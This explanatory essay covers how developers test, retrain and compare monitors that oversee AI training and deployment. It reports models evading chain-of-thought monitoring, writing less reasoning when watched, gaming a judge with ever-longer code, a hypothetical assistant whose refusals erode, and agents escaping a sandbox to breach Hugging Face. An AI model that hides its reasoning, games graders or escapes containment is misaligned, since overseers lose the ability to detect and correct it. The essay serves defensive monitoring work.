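OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers following the guidelines should tune graders (the monitors that supply the reward) to penalise exploits. They should also hide the model's chain of thought from automated graders, so that training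 does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning. Monitors that do not supply the reward can still read the chain of thought. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

Developers can break this rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had scored the chain of thought in some of its training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

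OpenAI's newer models have become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports figures from the system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-6 Astra. With chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking altered its reasoning as instructed only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but Astra did so 60.9% of the time. A model with this much control could leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a later system card, according to which GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

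According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates how easily a model can be monitored during training and before deployment, and reviews the model and its safeguards at each stage. Committing to test a monitor at each stage does not commit a developer to retrain it for each model. Meta's chat models are a clearer example of regular retraining, since Nie and colleagues described new reward models in every cycle.

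### Why a fixed schedule can fail

Retraining the monitor between rounds suits a system that changes only during those rounds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a system that changes all the time, using the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose parameters update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

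Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals, many for good reasons, such as testing their own company's security. CodeBot gradually learns that agreeing after an objection tends to please people, and its refusals weaken without anyone attacking it. The safety evaluation now describes an earlier model, and so do the results of any monitor tested on that model's outputs.

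The system changes faster when people use it more, so checking the monitor at fixed intervals can catch a decline too late. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of bad outputs when new, and misses another percentage point for every 10,000 updates to the system. If the system receives 10,000 updates a month, a developer who checks every three months will find a miss rate of 13%. If use grows tenfold and updates grow with it, the miss rate will reach 40% by the three-month check. Checking after every 30,000 updates would still catch the decline at 13%, after about nine days.

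The Oxford piece proposes "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. One possible measure is the KL divergence between the current system and the one whose outputs were last used to test the monitor, though a small divergence does not show that the monitor still works. Suppose the old system used a certain phrase in 1% of its responses and the new one uses it in all of them. If nothing else has changed, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the phrase fools the monitor, this change is enough to make the monitor useless, even though the true score in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues turned negative only after about 200 nats.

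A developer therefore needs other triggers besides a drift bound. Some appear during training without extra measurement, such as the sudden jump in reward that Hong and colleagues saw and the shrinking evaluations from Kenton and colleagues' judge. Signs like these justify collecting labels but not retraining straight away, because a policy can also earn more reward by improving.

A new kind of failure is another reason to retrain, and it can appear between scheduled retrainings. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

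Developers could also tie checks to capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders propose that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious gap here, because reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks could change what a monitor has to judge without changing perplexity much.

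The Oxford piece warns that if a system never stops learning, constant evaluations become part of what it learns from, so it may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. The piece also describes continual learning at scale as fairly distant for frontier models, so CodeBot illustrates a future problem. But a system already changes in a similar way during a long training run, and the argument for measuring change rather than time applies there too.

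### Whether retraining can help

Once a check shows that a monitor misses more bad outputs than it used to, the developer has to find out why. If the monitor's scores have merely shifted, a new alarm threshold may be enough. Otherwise, the developer can give reviewers a sample of the missed outputs with exactly the information the monitor receives. If the reviewers can tell that the outputs are bad, that information contains the evidence, and a retrained monitor may learn to use it.

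If skilled people cannot tell either, more labels will probably not help, and the monitor needs different evidence. In an extreme case from Astra's system card, the model wrote no reasoning during some successful simulated attacks and only called tools. Retraining cannot help a monitor that reads only reasoning catch such an attack, but a monitor that also reads the tool calls might catch it.

When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, the results depended on what evidence the judge received. The first judge read the code and looked at screenshots, and policies trained with it raised their scores by writing increasingly long code. The team then had a program click, scroll and fill in forms on each page in a live browser, and gave the judge a recording of this along with the code. The policy trained with this judge scored higher on test tasks, and its outputs stayed about the same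 length. The team did not try retraining the first judge, so the experiment does not show that retraining would have failed, but a screenshot cannot show whether a menu opens.

### Testing the old and new monitors on the same outputs

Suppose the evidence is adequate and the developer has retrained the monitor. A direct test of the new version has four steps:

1. Collect recent outputs from the latest system, including some that no monitor flagged.
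2. Have people, an answer key or executed tests label them good or bad. If people do the labelling, hide the monitors' scores from them.
3. Score every output with the old monitor and the new one, using the thresholds that each would have in practice.
4. Count the bad outputs that each monitor misses, the good ones that each flags, and the cases on which both are wrong.

The new monitor should not have been trained on any of these outputs, or it will look better than it is. A developer who tries several new monitors and keeps the best needs another fresh sample to measure that one fairly.

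The outputs should come from ordinary use where possible. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that, in one evaluation, Astra wrote a shorter chain of thought when told that someone was monitoring it. Outputs from an obvious test may therefore differ from those the monitor will receive in practice.

Labels are the expensive part of retraining and testing a monitor, but the Qwen Team found a cheap source in how the company's senior engineers reacted to a coding assistant, such as by telling it to undo a change. Excluding the opening request of each conversation, 20.0% of the engineers' messages expressed a negative reaction to the previous answer and 3.5% a positive one. The engineers made these judgements themselves, although the team used a language model to extract them from the messages. These labels are better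 for finding visible failures than hidden ones, because users won't complain about errors they don't notice.

Developers also need to know where their older labels came from. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including as a grader or a source of training data. A developer who discovers that a misaligned model labelled a monitor's training data has reason to relabel the data and retrain the monitor, even if the system it oversees hasn't changed.

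### An example with 100 bad outputs

Suppose the sample contains 100 bad outputs. The old monitor misses 30 of them, and the new one misses 15, including 12 that the old one also misses.

| | New monitor catches | New monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor catches | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| Old monitor misses | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The developer can compare the monitors using the 21 outputs that only one of them caught. The new monitor caught 18 and the old one 3. If the two were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that caught any given output, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about 0.15% of the time. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the new monitor misses fewer of the system's current bad outputs.

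The 12 shared misses show how much the developer would gain by running both. Together the monitors catch 88 of the 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss 30% × 15%, or 4.5 of the 100, and together they would catch 95.5. The formula for P(both wrong) gives a correlation between their misses of

*r* = (0.12 − 0.045) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.46

Retraining has therefore corrected many of the old monitor's errors, but the two monitors still share some. The developer should read those 12 outputs, since they may use a trick that appears in neither monitor's training data, or catching them may require evidence that neither monitor receives. This correlation is only between the two monitors. Measuring the monitor's independence from the system would also require labelled good outputs.

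### What the second monitor costs

Keeping the old monitor running alongside the new one catches three more bad outputs, but it also adds false alarms. Suppose the same sample has 10,000 good outputs, of which the old monitor flags 500 and the new one 400, with 200 flagged by both. If an alarm from either monitor sends an output to a human reviewer, the reviewers receive 700 false alarms instead of 400, which is 100 more for each extra catch.

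The developer could instead lower the new monitor's threshold until it also produces 700 false alarms. If its scores for good and bad outputs are normally distributed with equal spread, its *d′* is about 2.8 and it would then catch 90 or 91 of the bad outputs, more than the 88 that the two monitors catch together. If the two monitors' misses were independent, the pair would catch 95 or 96 and be the better choice. Whether a second monitor is worth running therefore depends on how much their misses overlap, which a developer should measure before adding one.

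Reviewing only the outputs that both monitors flag would cut the false alarms to 200, but reviewers would see only 67 of the 100 bad outputs. This may be acceptable for minor faults that recur often, since the developer will have other chances to notice them, but it would be a poor rule for rare and serious failures.

Running both the old and new monitors also takes more compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference (running a model) that it monitors. A second system of the same size would bring that to about 40%. If the old monitor adds little to detection, the developer can save a copy and run it only on test samples, as a fixed point of comparison.

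### Finding the bad outputs that neither monitor flags

In practice, the developer doesn't have a complete set of 100 bad outputs. The easiest ones to find are those that at least one monitor has flagged, but a test built only from these leaves out the outputs that both monitors miss, so the two together appear to catch every bad output.

Statistics offers a tempting shortcut called capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If two searches are independent, the overlap between what they find indicates how much both have missed. The old monitor found 70 bad outputs, the new one found 85, and 67 were in both groups. The estimated total is

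70 × 85 / 67 ≈ 88.8

The monitors found 88 different bad outputs between them, so the method implies that they missed about one, but they actually missed 12. The method assumes independence, which is what the developer wants to test.

A sounder method is to label a random sample of what neither monitor flagged. OpenAI does something similar with its two layers of monitoring, a set of probes followed by an AI reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. (Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.) Because the reviewer is an AI, its verdicts are not outside labels, and a mistake it shares with the probes could go undetected.

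The sample has to be large. In the example, the two monitors flag 788 outputs and leave 9,312 unflagged, including the 12 shared misses. The developer could label all the flagged outputs and a random 5% of the rest, about 1,250 in total instead of 10,100. But the 5% sample would contain none of the 12 misses more than half the time. With a hundred times as much activity, a 5% sample would contain about 60 of 1,200 shared misses, which is enough for a fair estimate, but the developer would have to label more than 46,000 unflagged outputs. A developer with less activity or less money can add planted bad outputs, whose labels are known in advance, but the system's own hidden failures may look different.

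### Old incidents and new attacks

A new monitor may catch the latest tricks but no longer catch older ones. Backtesting, which means running a monitor on recorded cases, guards against this. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists it among the measures in OpenAI's guidelines.

OpenAI used this method on a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging for that attack, but OpenAI had strengthened the monitoring after studying the attack.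 A replay also can't show how the agents would have responded to the new monitor.

In September, a model OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network service. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, in real time rather than in a replay, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This one detection does not show how often the monitoring misses incidents, because undetected incidents would not be counted. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards), and audits of current internal traffic. Of these, the audits are the closest to a test on fresh outputs.

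A monitor that supplies the reward needs a harder test, because training will push the system towards outputs that the monitor overrates, and an ordinary sample contains few of the most overrated ones. The developer can draw many responses to each prompt and have only the one that the new monitor scores highest labelled. If these top-scoring responses are worse than ones with middling scores, training against the monitor will probably make the system worse. A more demanding test, which Anil and colleagues used on their verifiers, is to freeze the new monitor and train a copy of the system against it before the main run.

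### Choosing among the four options

The choice depends most on how many outside labels the developer has. A developer with few labels can do better by freezing the monitor, keeping the training run short and using the labels for tests than by retraining the monitor on labels from the system itself. When there are enough outside labels for each round, periodic retraining is the best supported option for general tasks, particularly if the developer keeps the earlier data and restarts the system from a common base. The case for co-training is strongest where a program can check the answers.

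Most of the experiments concern monitors that supply the reward, so advice about retraining monitors that only watch is largely inferred from those experiments.

In the table, E marks an entry that rests on experiments and J one that rests on judgement, including inferences from arithmetic.

| Option | Role of the monitor | Supply of outside labels | Speed of the system's change |
|---|---|---|---|
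| Freeze | Supplying the reward in a short run (E), or serving as a fixed comparison (J) | Too few to retrain, but enough to test for exploitation (J) | Slow, or held back by a KL penalty (E) |
| Recalibrate | Watching only (J) | Recent good outputs to set the false-alarm rate, and bad ones to count misses (J) | Any speed, provided the monitor still separates good outputs from bad (J) |
| Retrain between rounds | Supplying the reward (E) or watching (J) | About 1,000 new comparisons a round for a small reward model (E), probably more for harder tasks (J) | Moderate, with shorter rounds if tests show a rapid decline (J) |
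| Co-train | Supplying the reward (E) | A continuous automatic supply, such as an answer key in mathematics (E) or a reliable program in another field (J) | Fast enough for the system to exploit a frozen monitor within one run (E) |
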